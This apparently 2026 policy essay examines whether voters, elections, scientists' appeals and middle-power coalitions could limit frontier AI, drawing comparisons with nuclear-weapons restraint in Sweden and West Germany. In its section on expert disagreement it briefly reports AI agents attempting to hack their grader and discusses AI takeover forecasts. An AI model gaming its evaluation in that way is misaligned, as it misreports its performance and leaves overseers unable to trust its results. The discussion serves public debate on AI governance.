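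Both sides of that dispute can accept that American institutions make it hard to change policy, and this matters more for AI than the dispute itself. Inaction kept most countries from building a nuclear bomb, but it lets companies go on building frontier AI, so the obstacles that might once have prevented a bomb programme now protect the companies. If AI limits fared like the average popular proposal in Gilens and Page's study, they would be more likely to fail than to pass even with 80% support, and a pause or ban has less support than that in most polls.

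For public opinion to limit AI, enough voters must care about the issue for politicians to notice, and a party must expect to gain by offering what those voters want. Voters also need an institution through which they can get it, and a government able and willing to carry it out. In the United States, some of these conditions hold for data centres, but hardly any hold for frontier models.

### How much AI matters to voters

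Salience is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues, whichever side they take. Eight in ten respondents told AP-NORC that human control was important, but this result does not measure salience because the question was about priorities within AI policy. A respondent could answer "extremely important" and still vote entirely on food prices.

In July the centre-left think tank Third Way and the polling firm GBAO surveyed 1,000 registered voters about technology. Whittaker (2026) reports in *Proceed with Caution* that these voters worried most about immediate risks to themselves and their families. A lost job or a higher electricity bill fits that description much better than loss of control over a future model does.

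Lakshya Jain, who runs political data at The Argument, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs think AI's dangers stay theoretical for voters who don't see the effects in their own lives. Opinion can move quickly once they do, but Yank-Jacobs worries that this would take a crisis. If so, public pressure may come too late to prevent the disasters that limits on frontier AI are meant to avert. A smaller incident might be enough, but AP-NORC's poll after the attack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face found the same level of concern as Pew's poll in February.

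Data centres are the part of AI that people can see from their homes. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 61% of Americans oppose new ones in their area, up 12 points since February and March, while broader views of AI stayed stable.

Most objections to data centres have little to do with AI itself. In RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*, half of the answers about what bothers people most about data centres were water (18%), energy (18%) or wider environmental effects (14%). Another 14% were negative views of AI. A politician who promised to ban superintelligence would therefore not be addressing most of these voters' main complaint.

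### Democrats and the Sanders-Casar bill

Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. This gives both parties a reason to compete for worried voters, but they can satisfy those voters with much less than a ban.

Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence when he and Casar announced their bill on 3 September, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Besides the ban and pause, the bill would create a new cabinet-level agency, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage, including before release, and supervise the removal of dangerous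 capabilities. A company that broke the law could face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would have to seek international agreements against superintelligence and could use export controls to stop others from building it.

Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, Cappelletti reports. But in August, before the bill, Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic candidates for president in 2028 whether they supported Sanders's call for AI companies to stop building machines that people cannot control, and only one gave a direct answer (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). Democrats had also publicly attacked the data-centre moratorium that Sanders proposed in March, calling it "China First" and "idiocy" (BeInCrypto, *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated*, 2026). After announcing the ban, Sanders told Semafor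 that candidates had to start talking about the issue now (Wu, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, 2026).

Caution makes electoral sense for Democrats. A candidate who proposes mandatory testing can appeal to nearly everyone who thinks AI is moving too fast, and doesn't have to explain why China should be allowed to catch up. Senator Chris Van Hollen took roughly that position in September, calling for slowing AI development until there are rules in place, including mandatory safeguards and a testing regime (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026). Competition between the parties is therefore more likely to produce safety conditions on frontier models than a cap or a ban. Whether those conditions limited development would depend on whether a company could still use a model internally after it failed its tests.

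The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and someone will have to reintroduce it. Its prospects should then improve a little, because Democrats won control of Congress in November and will choose which bills get a committee hearing. A hearing would give the possible presidential candidates less excuse for not answering.

### What the midterms showed

The AI industry spent heavily on the elections through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state rules. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen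 and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive general election. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". The state had last elected a Democratic senator in 1998. Chow (2026) concludes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

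The results are weaker evidence than they seem that voters punished opponents of regulation. Most Republicans in the closest races lost, whether Leading the Future or Public First funded them. If voters had been punishing opponents of regulation, the Republicans funded by Public First should have done better. A bad year for Republicans explains both sets of losses more simply, though anger about data centres may have added to the losses in some states.

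White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. This result is also widely quoted, but it is mostly about crypto. Crypto groups supplied about two thirds of the $250 million, including $64 million in a failed attempt to stop Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate.

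The clearest fight over AI itself was June's Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI safety, finished second. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent nearly twice as much, about $15 million, for him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future helped to defeat a particular critic but did not get a friendlier representative. The race is evidence that neither network can count on buying the result it wants.

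Money can also influence politicians it is never used against. Election results don't show when a candidate keeps quiet about AI to avoid an $8 million opposition campaign. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that crypto groups get much of their influence in Congress from lawmakers' fear of their dominance, and that their losses have reduced this fear. The same may be true of Leading the Future, which ended the campaign with just over $20 million left. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI groups had begun to change tactics before election day because of the bipartisan backlash. In the general election, Leading the Future put most of its money into safe seats, where it could gain allies but not change the outcome.

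### Where voters already have a say

On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reports. This is one of the clearest cases of public opinion reaching a decision, because the question was specific, the people most affected could answer it directly, and no legislature had to agree. State governments have been responding too. Texas and New York have both paused permits for large data centres, so the pressure works under Republican as well as Democratic leaders.

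If one town refuses a data center, the developer builds elsewhere. But if dozens of towns and several large states refuse, construction becomes slower and more expensive, and the public could restrain frontier AI mostly by trying to protect its water and electricity supplies.

Such a limit might not last, because companies could remove many of the objections without slowing down. In March, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a White House "Ratepayer Protection Pledge", promising to build their own energy infrastructure so that households would not pay for it. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for banning a local data centre fell by 19 points when the alternative included safeguards. A developer that supplied its own power, used less water and promised safety measures might win over many of the people who voted no in November.

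A state ballot measure could address frontier models directly, for example by requiring outside evaluation of large models during training. California allows citizens to put proposed laws to a vote, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there. The industry would spend heavily against such a measure, and a defeat can strengthen the side that wants to build, as the Swiss votes on nuclear weapons showed. Going by the polls, campaigners would have a much better chance of passing required safeguards than a ban.

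A federal law that barred states from regulating AI would stop voters from getting AI limits through state law. Only 16% of voters want such a ban, according to the AI Policy Institute. Half would let states regulate AI until Congress passes its own rules, and another 20% would let them do so indefinitely.

### A president who can say no

The American government is better able than any other to limit frontier AI because most of the companies developing it are under its jurisdiction. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit their models voluntarily for a security review, the Miami Herald reports. A week later, 68% of respondents in an AI Policy Institute poll, including 64% of Republicans, supported a formal review before the most advanced models could be widely released. Respondents preferred required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, so the order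 falls short of what most of them wanted.

In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI and 31% approved. But he cannot run for president again, and he justifies his position by pointing to China. The obvious answer to that argument is an international agreement, which the Sanders-Casar bill would require the United States to seek. The public is much less united on international coordination. When Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered voters in May, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. The majorities of Democrats and Republicans, six in ten in each party, took opposite sides.

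A Democratic Congress cannot enact AI limits over Trump's opposition on its own. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Any federal limit before 2029 therefore needs either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

Republicans have broken with the White House on AI before. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill, after Republican governors and senators objected to it. The vote protected the states' power to regulate AI but did not limit any AI model, and in December 2025 Trump ordered his Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Still, the vote shows how a Republican revolt could work. Erlander gave way on the Swedish bomb because part of his own party was ready to fight him in public, even though most voters did not yet oppose it. Republicans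 who want limits on AI have more public support than Inga Thorsson had in 1956, but so far they have no organised group in Congress willing to hold up something Trump wants.

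## Can scientists and campaigners turn alarm into national limits?

Scientists who fear a technology can warn the public, advise governments in private, or refuse to do the work. Nuclear physicists tried all three in the 1950s. The people who build frontier AI have mostly relied on public warnings, which got an unusually fast response in September 2026, when leaders of 20 countries issued a joint appeal twelve days after a researcher publicly announced his resignation from Anthropic. But the warnings have not yet led any country to limit its own frontier AI, and hardly anyone has tried a collective refusal.

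### What the physicists tried

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war that Albert Einstein and nine other scientists had also signed. The historian Lawrence Wittner argues in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997) that such warnings helped start a movement that pushed governments into a pause in nuclear testing in 1958 and a partial test ban in 1963. Public alarm produced a limit, but mainly on the part of the danger that people could picture. The ban covered tests in the atmosphere, which spread the fallout that frightened people, but the superpowers went on testing underground.

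The manifesto also called on scientists to meet. In July 1957, 22 of them from both sides of the Cold War gathered in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, and the Pugwash conferences have continued ever since. Participants came as individuals, talked in private and took what they had learned back to their governments. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) credits such contacts with helping to persuade Soviet leaders to accept limits on missile defence, which the two superpowers agreed in 1972. American scientists had argued for years that missile defences would only make the other side build more missiles. Evangelista finds that a few Soviet scientists with access to the leadership could change policy quickly, but lost their influence just as quickly when the leaders stopped listening.

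The best-known refusal came from West Germany. In April 1957 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer described tactical nuclear weapons as little more than a further development of artillery, much as the Swiss government would in 1962. A week later, on 12 April, eighteen physicists replied with the Göttingen declaration. They included the Nobel laureates Otto Hahn, Max Born, Werner Heisenberg and Max von Laue. The group explained that a single tactical weapon could do about as much damage as the Hiroshima bomb, advised their country to renounce all nuclear weapons, and declared that none of them would help to make, test or use one.

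The effect of that refusal is hard to isolate, because in October 1954 Adenauer had already promised West Germany's future NATO allies that the country would not make nuclear weapons on its own soil, which was the work the physicists were refusing to do. When he met five of them on 17 April, he conceded nothing new by agreeing to a joint statement that West Germany would still not produce nuclear weapons and so had no reason to ask for their help.

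The government did want to equip its army with weapons that could fire American nuclear warheads, and the physicists failed to stop this. Adenauer won an absolute majority in September 1957, and parliament approved the plan the following March. Well over 100,000 people demonstrated against it in Hamburg that April without changing the decision.

The declaration may have mattered more than this suggests. Adenauer's promise did not cover weapons made abroad, and in 1957 and 1958 his defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, secretly negotiated with France and Italy to produce them jointly. Germany would have needed physicists for the project, and many of its best had publicly refused to take part in such work. But Charles de Gaulle ended the project in 1958, before their refusal was tested. Historians therefore have stronger grounds for saying that the declaration opened the West German debate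 and changed what German scientists thought they owed the public than for saying that it prevented a bomb.

### Four appeals about AI

AI researchers began with open letters. The Future of Life Institute organised *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023 and the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Employees of the leading companies followed in July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and in September the heads of several of those companies also called for slower development.

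| Appeal | Demand | Supporters | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, with a government moratorium if companies refused | More than 30,000 people, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk | No leading company paused, and Musk announced his own, xAI, that July |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it | More than 100,000 people, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon | No government adopted it, though the Sanders-Casar bill has a similar aim |
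| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development | 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies | Amodei took up the idea, and the phrase, in September |
| Company heads, September 2026 | A slower pace, with more outside scrutiny and coordination | Amodei, Sam Altman, Musk and others, but not Mark Zuckerberg | A voluntary accord with the White House, and evaluators inside some companies |

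Employees of leading AI companies asked for less than the letters of 2023 and 2025, which called for a pause and a prohibition and were signed mostly by people outside those companies. The employees asked for the means to slow down later, arguing that society "may need the option to buy time", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

They justified this by arguing that no company or country wants to slow down alone and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow everyone down together. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that going slower would help but that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally.

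Company leaders signed alongside junior staff. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 names on 28 July, and the final list includes Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he would also like the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved, and several signatories had the authority to start that work.

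The company heads' demands in September were more specific. Amodei first wanted outside evaluators to have the same ongoing access as employees, followed by coordination among democratic countries and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and both OpenAI and Anthropic committed to letting them in. Altman said AI should develop more slowly than it otherwise could, but that this did not mean stopping. Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown, although Meta's chief AI scientist had signed the employees' statement.

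*Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) reported on 15 September that President Trump was also resisting a slowdown and had lashed out at Anthropic. Two weeks later he and six AI companies signed an accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

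Amodei is more favorable, noting that the accord encourages the whole industry to take steps like the ones he had proposed on evaluators. He and Basu can both be right. Outside inspection of AI companies is more likely than it was in August, and it could reveal a reason to stop a training run. But the call for a slower pace was dropped in negotiation with a government that disagreed with it.

### From a resignation to an appeal in twelve days

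On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that public attention to AI risk then surged (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on getting AI systems to behave as people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger thought it more than 10% likely that AI would kill all humans within the next decade. Three days after Coxon's post, the heads of the biggest companies endorsed a slower pace.

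Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (16 September 2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, called it very thought-provoking that three heads of the largest American AI companies were warning about their own businesses. He said the authorities would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they produced. He was in close contact with colleagues abroad about a political response and was ready to discuss it at the UN General Assembly the following week. Five days later, he and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.

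This is unusually good evidence that a warning influenced a government, because Støre gave his reason in public before the appeal existed. Researchers often wait decades for private papers that show why ministers acted. The text of the Call is further evidence. It cites the warnings of "leading scientists and executives", and it also seems to borrow from the AI employees' earlier statement. A sentence in that statement begins "To realize AI's potential, industry, government, and society at large", and one in the Call begins "To realise AI's potential, industry, governments and society". Both documents then mention addressing risks and strengthening oversight. The resemblance could be a coincidence, but more likely someone drafting the Call had read the employees' statement.

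However, the diplomats who drafted the Call kept the employees' alarm but left out their main point, the idea of slowing down. They needed 20 governments to agree within days. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the sentence they adapted is about having an option to buy time. The Call's version ends "must act now", and the demands that follow are for testing, common standards and a possible new institution.

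We also can't tell from Støre's remarks which warning mattered. He spoke of the company heads, while the news agency's reporter brought up Hubinger and the employees. A warning from researchers alone might not have moved him. The General Assembly also gave him a date and an audience that he would not have had at another time of year. His account explains only what Norway did, and Kenya and Singapore may have signed for quite different reasons.

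His comparison with arms makers also shows how little a Norwegian prime minister can do about the danger he described. Norway's government could easily intervene at Kongsberg, the country's main arms manufacturer, because it owns half the company, but it has no comparable power over Anthropic. A week after the launch, experts in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026) said the Call was toothless. One of them, Professor Morten Goodwin, said it had no real power.

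*Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026) reports that the Norwegian government was working on a new AI safety strategy by October. At a November meeting of Nordic-Baltic ministers, Norway announced that frontier AI safety would be its main focus when it chairs the region's cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). The ministers also adopted a statement on digital sovereignty, an idea usually used to argue for building more at home. Norway's AI safety strategy would be a natural place for a rule about which training runs the country will host, but neither Støre nor his digitalisation minister has proposed one.

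### Protesters and lobbyists

PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems. It has groups in many countries, but its protests have been small. In May 2024, before an AI summit in Seoul, its members demonstrated in about a dozen countries, in some places with only a handful of people. About 60 gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025 to accuse the company of breaking a promise on safety reporting. In February 2026 PauseAI and an allied group marched past AI companies' offices in London with a few hundred people. The march was one of the largest protests against AI up to that point.

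These numbers are tiny compared with the turnout at the Hamburg demonstration of 1958. But that demonstration failed, and PauseAI has had more success with small groups of well-placed people. Two months after the protest at DeepMind, 60 British parliamentarians made the same accusation against Google in a letter organised by PauseAI. ControlAI, another campaign group, relies mainly on meeting legislators one by one. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

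Britain still has no such rules. The supporters have lent their names but, unlike Inga Thorsson's faction in Sweden, have not threatened to make trouble for the government.

Individual protesters have sometimes aimed at company heads instead. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside DeepMind to get its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say he would pause if the other developers did. Hassabis did not say so then. In Davos the following January, an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one, and he said he thought he would. The hunger strike may have had nothing to do with his answer, and nobody expects the condition to be met soon. But a statement like that makes it easier for a government to propose a joint slowdown, because the company can't easily say it always opposed the idea.

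Campaigners have also sought allies with more members than they have. Pause AI and ControlAI both endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a text from March about keeping humans in charge of AI. So did the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. AMSA had a similar mix of supporters in Sweden. Unions and churches can reach millions of voters who would never join a march about extinction, and politicians already have reasons to listen to them. Choosing a demand will be difficult for the coalition, because actors may care most about companies copying their faces and voices, and a law that solved that problem would not advance Pause AI's goals.

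### What should a government do when experts disagree?

The Göttingen physicists told the public what a bomb would do, which anyone with the relevant training could work out and no competent colleague would have denied. AI researchers are making forecasts about systems that don't exist yet, and they disagree with one another.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, has warned of an AI takeover for years. In *My Views on "Doom"* (2023) he put the probability at 22%. One of his worries, set out in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), is that training rewards AI for doing well on what people can measure rather than for doing what they want. The Hugging Face agents' attempt to hack their grader is a small example.

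Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, because people and organisations change slowly. They argue that a model's scores on standard tests are a poor guide to its usefulness in real work, and they are sceptical of forecasts of superintelligence. They recommend making society more resilient to unforeseen accidents and misuse.

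The two sides are partly describing different institutions. A hospital may take ten years to reorganise itself around AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, while an AI company may hand most of its research to AI within two. The danger Christiano describes arises inside the company, where there are few slow institutions to delay it. So the main disagreement is about whether AI can take over AI research. The acceleration of 2026 makes this easier to imagine than it was when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, but their point about tests still matters. AI will take over research more slowly than test scores suggest if good research depends on judgement that tests don't capture, but the change could be quick if research is mostly running experiments and checking results.

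A minister can't settle this disagreement, and may conclude that doing nothing is the cautious choice. The headline of Urke's article quotes someone in the Norwegian debate saying it is hard to know how much to regulate a technology. Disagreement also weakened the 2023 pause letter. It cited a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, but the paper's lead authors criticised the letter for focusing on imagined future minds instead of the harm that companies were already doing.

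Experts who disagree about extinction can still agree about some policies. The security specialists in Hall, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, think the incidents already on record call for tighter oversight, not panic. Inspecting a company's training runs makes sense on both their view and Christiano's. A minister can also check an incident report in a way that nobody can check a 10% probability, which is one person's judgement, however well informed.

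A cap on training is harder to justify to both camps. Someone who sees a one-in-five chance of an AI takeover would accept a large economic loss to prevent it, while someone who expects AI to spread slowly would rather spend the money on defences. A government could reduce this disagreement by announcing in advance what evidence would lead it to impose a cap, such as an AI system that improved its successor without human help. If no such evidence appeared, there would be no cap, and those who expect slow change would lose nothing.

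### Warnings that suit the company

Dave Karpf, a political communication scholar, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that company heads may have their own reasons to sound the alarm. Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for a slower one. It was also preparing to go public and telling investors that it could address a market worth $30 trillion. A coordinated slowdown could preserve the companies' current ranking, with Anthropic first. Amodei promises that pacing would not make developers sacrifice commercial advantage. Talk of extinction also signals to investors that the product is extremely powerful.

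The suspicion is reasonable. Karpf calls the present race between a few unencumbered companies a recipe for the worst possible outcomes, and he wants someone other than the companies to regulate it. If Amodei's motives are mixed, that is a reason not to let him write the rules, but it does not support the conclusion opponents of regulation usually draw, that the danger is invented. The Göttingen physicists also had interests, since they hoped to build up civilian nuclear power and said so in their declaration, and they were still right about tactical weapons.

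Self-interest also explains some of the warnings better than others. Coxon gave up his job. Hubinger said publicly that his employer had no plan, which is hard to explain as marketing. Meta employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* although their chief executive opposes a coordinated slowdown. Their warnings deserve more weight than those of someone about to sell shares, but Støre found the company heads' warnings the most striking.

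A government can test whether a company sincerely supports caution by asking it to back a binding rule that would disadvantage it, such as a longer wait before it uses a new model for research. A company fails this test if it endorses caution in general but lobbies against each particular rule.

### Can refusal still work?

People who quit can usually be replaced. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, once it was clear that Germany was not close to having a bomb, and the United States still built one within a year. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, so it can presumably find another researcher to do Coxon's work.

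Both men nevertheless had more influence after they left than the loss of one employee would explain. Rotblat helped found Pugwash and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with it. Coxon's departure started the chain of events that led to the Call. People take a public warning more seriously when someone gives up a job to make it. Resignations become less useful when repeated, since newspapers will not give the tenth the attention they gave the first.

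Employees can do more when they refuse together. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. But other companies took over the work, so the protest did not restrain the United States as a whole, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025.

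OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 how much power they could have. After the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days. They used that power to restore their chief executive, not to slow AI development. None of the 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* threatened to withhold their work. If the chief scientists and senior researchers among them withheld it until governments had the tools the signatories asked for, their companies would struggle to replace them quickly.

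Researchers' power over AI companies may not last, because AI is already doing part of their work. The more research a company can hand to its models, the less it needs its researchers' consent. A bomb programme in the 1950s, by contrast, could not replace its physicists.

A refusal by scientists is more likely to succeed in a country with few specialists. The 18 physicists at Göttingen were a large part of West Germany's expertise, and few people in Switzerland or Norway have trained a large model. Many of them work at public universities, where they may lose less by refusing than an employee with company shares would. If the staff of a national laboratory declared that they would not train a model above a certain size without outside evaluation, their government would struggle to proceed without them. It could still hire from abroad or buy an American model. But it would be giving up something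 it had not already renounced, whereas Adenauer had already made such a promise by 1957.

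## Where does the comparison with the bomb fail?

Sweden could have built a bomb, and its government controlled the work. The weapon had almost no civilian use, a test explosion would have shown everyone that Sweden had one, and Swedes had two decades to decide. Hardly any of this is true of frontier AI. Some of these differences matter less than they seem to, but two are serious. Nobody has found a good place to set a limit on AI development, and companies can pass any limit while a government is still deliberating. Austria is a closer comparison because its voters kept a finished nuclear power plant from opening in 1978.

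### Giving up what one could never build

Most of the governments that called for control of frontier AI in 2026 gave up little or nothing by doing so, because they have no company that could build it.

The hardware gap is smaller than people thought. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The new European lab EFAI and the Swiss supercomputer Alps could each perform that many operations within a year if they did little else.

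Neither would produce a frontier model that way without the methods that let Anthropic do so much with so few operations. A training run of 10^26 operations takes roughly 70 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. But Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Some of that pays for serving customers, and some for the experiments that come before a successful model. A middle power could afford the final run and still lack the research behind it. The objection therefore holds for almost every country outside the United States and China, though it would weaken if the methods leaked or someone published them.

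### What countries behind the frontier could withhold

A country without a frontier developer can still refuse to supply the people who have one.

| What a country could withhold | Who has it | Likely effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | Mainly the Netherlands and Japan | Fewer advanced chips within a few years | The United States makes some of the parts |
| Data-centre sites | Canada, Norway, the Emirates and others | Slower or more expensive expansion | Companies can build elsewhere |
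| Market access | The EU, Britain, Japan, India | Lost sales for developers | Local firms lose the best models |
| Talent | Britain, France, Canada | Fewer researchers for American companies | A democracy can't stop people from emigrating |
| Legitimacy | Countries that others trust | Weaker claims by the superpowers to speak for everyone | A determined government can ignore it |

Chip-making equipment gives its holders the most power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and its engineers maintain the installed machines. In January 2023, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to withhold some of this equipment from China at the request of the United States. ECFR's *The power of control* reports that the three governments held no press conference and issued no joint statement.

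No government has used this power against American AI companies, and the countries that have it are aligning more closely with the United States. BISI's *US-Led Tech Supply Chain Alignment ‘Pax Silica’* lists the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the Emirates among the members of Pax Silica, the US-led group on the AI supply chain. A Dutch government that wanted to slow OpenAI would have to break with that group and give up a large part of the sales of the country's most valuable company.

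China has shown that withholding can work even against the United States. It sharply cut its exports of critical minerals during 2025, and Teer (2025), in *Tech War 2.0*, concludes that this forced Washington to retreat from technology controls it had called non-negotiable. But China was threatening nearly every industry at once, and it could withstand the retaliation. Teer thinks Europe is vulnerable to the same pressure, because China now knows it can disrupt European industry with little harm to itself.

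Export controls also let some technology through. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) argues that the list of controls grew over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and that the Soviet Union got key technologies anyway. In the best-known breach, companies from two countries that strongly supported the alliance, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg, supplied equipment that helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers.

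Legitimacy is harder to measure. A country that turned away a large data centre would have some of the standing that Sweden had in the disarmament talks of the 1960s, and more than a country that had only signed an appeal.

A government could also use its leverage to get a better deal from the winners. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay from the research group Forethought, advises middle powers to build factories, batteries and chips rather than try to catch up with American models. They could then push for equal access to frontier AI and for military AI that obeys international law. This may be sensible advice, but it would not limit anyone's AI. Of everything in the table, only refusing to host data centres or to use frontier models would limit the country itself.

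### A coalition without the superpowers

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* combines several of these measures in a treaty. It starts from countries that can neither compete in the race nor make the superpowers stop. They may be left with what it calls the "Vassal's Wager", which means allying with a superpower and hoping it still respects their sovereignty after it wins. Membership of Pax Silica looks much like that wager.

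Members of the proposed coalition would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. The treaty would list red lines for AI research and attach a penalty to each. Penalties would rise from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. All members would act together so that no single country faced all the retaliation alone. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence, arguing that the most dangerous research is equivalent to an armed attack.

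The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both the world's GDP and its population. Population is the harder condition to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together easily have enough GDP, but less than a tenth of the world's people. The EU and India together would just meet both conditions at current exchange rates. India did not sign September's Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at its launch, and early in 2026 it was discussing joining Pax Silica.

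This design has two strengths. The red lines would bind members too, so EFAI's founding governments would be offering to give something up, as Sweden did in 1962 when it made its own restraint depend on an end to nuclear testing. The delayed start would also let a government commit early without giving anything up until others had joined.

The United States would start as a non-member, so restricting its AI services would first hurt the coalition's own hospitals, banks and software companies. Washington could also approach members one at a time, offering one of them cheap chips and reminding another that it depends on American protection. Heavy penalties for leaving might hold the coalition together, but they would make governments more reluctant to join. The claim of self-defence is the weakest part. Few lawyers would call a training run an armed attack, and the countries most likely to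 carry out such a run have nuclear weapons.

The proposal concedes that timing is critical, because even total isolation may not deter a superpower that thinks victory is close. AI companies used AI to speed up their own work in 2026, so that point may be closer now than it was when most such plans were drafted. The coalition would probably succeed only if many people in Washington and Beijing already wanted to slow down and could cite it as a reason.

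Other plans begin with the superpowers. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs, track AI chips and outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence. They believe these measures would be technically sufficient if countries adopted them today, but admit that the political will does not exist.

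### Do armed forces make restraint impossible?

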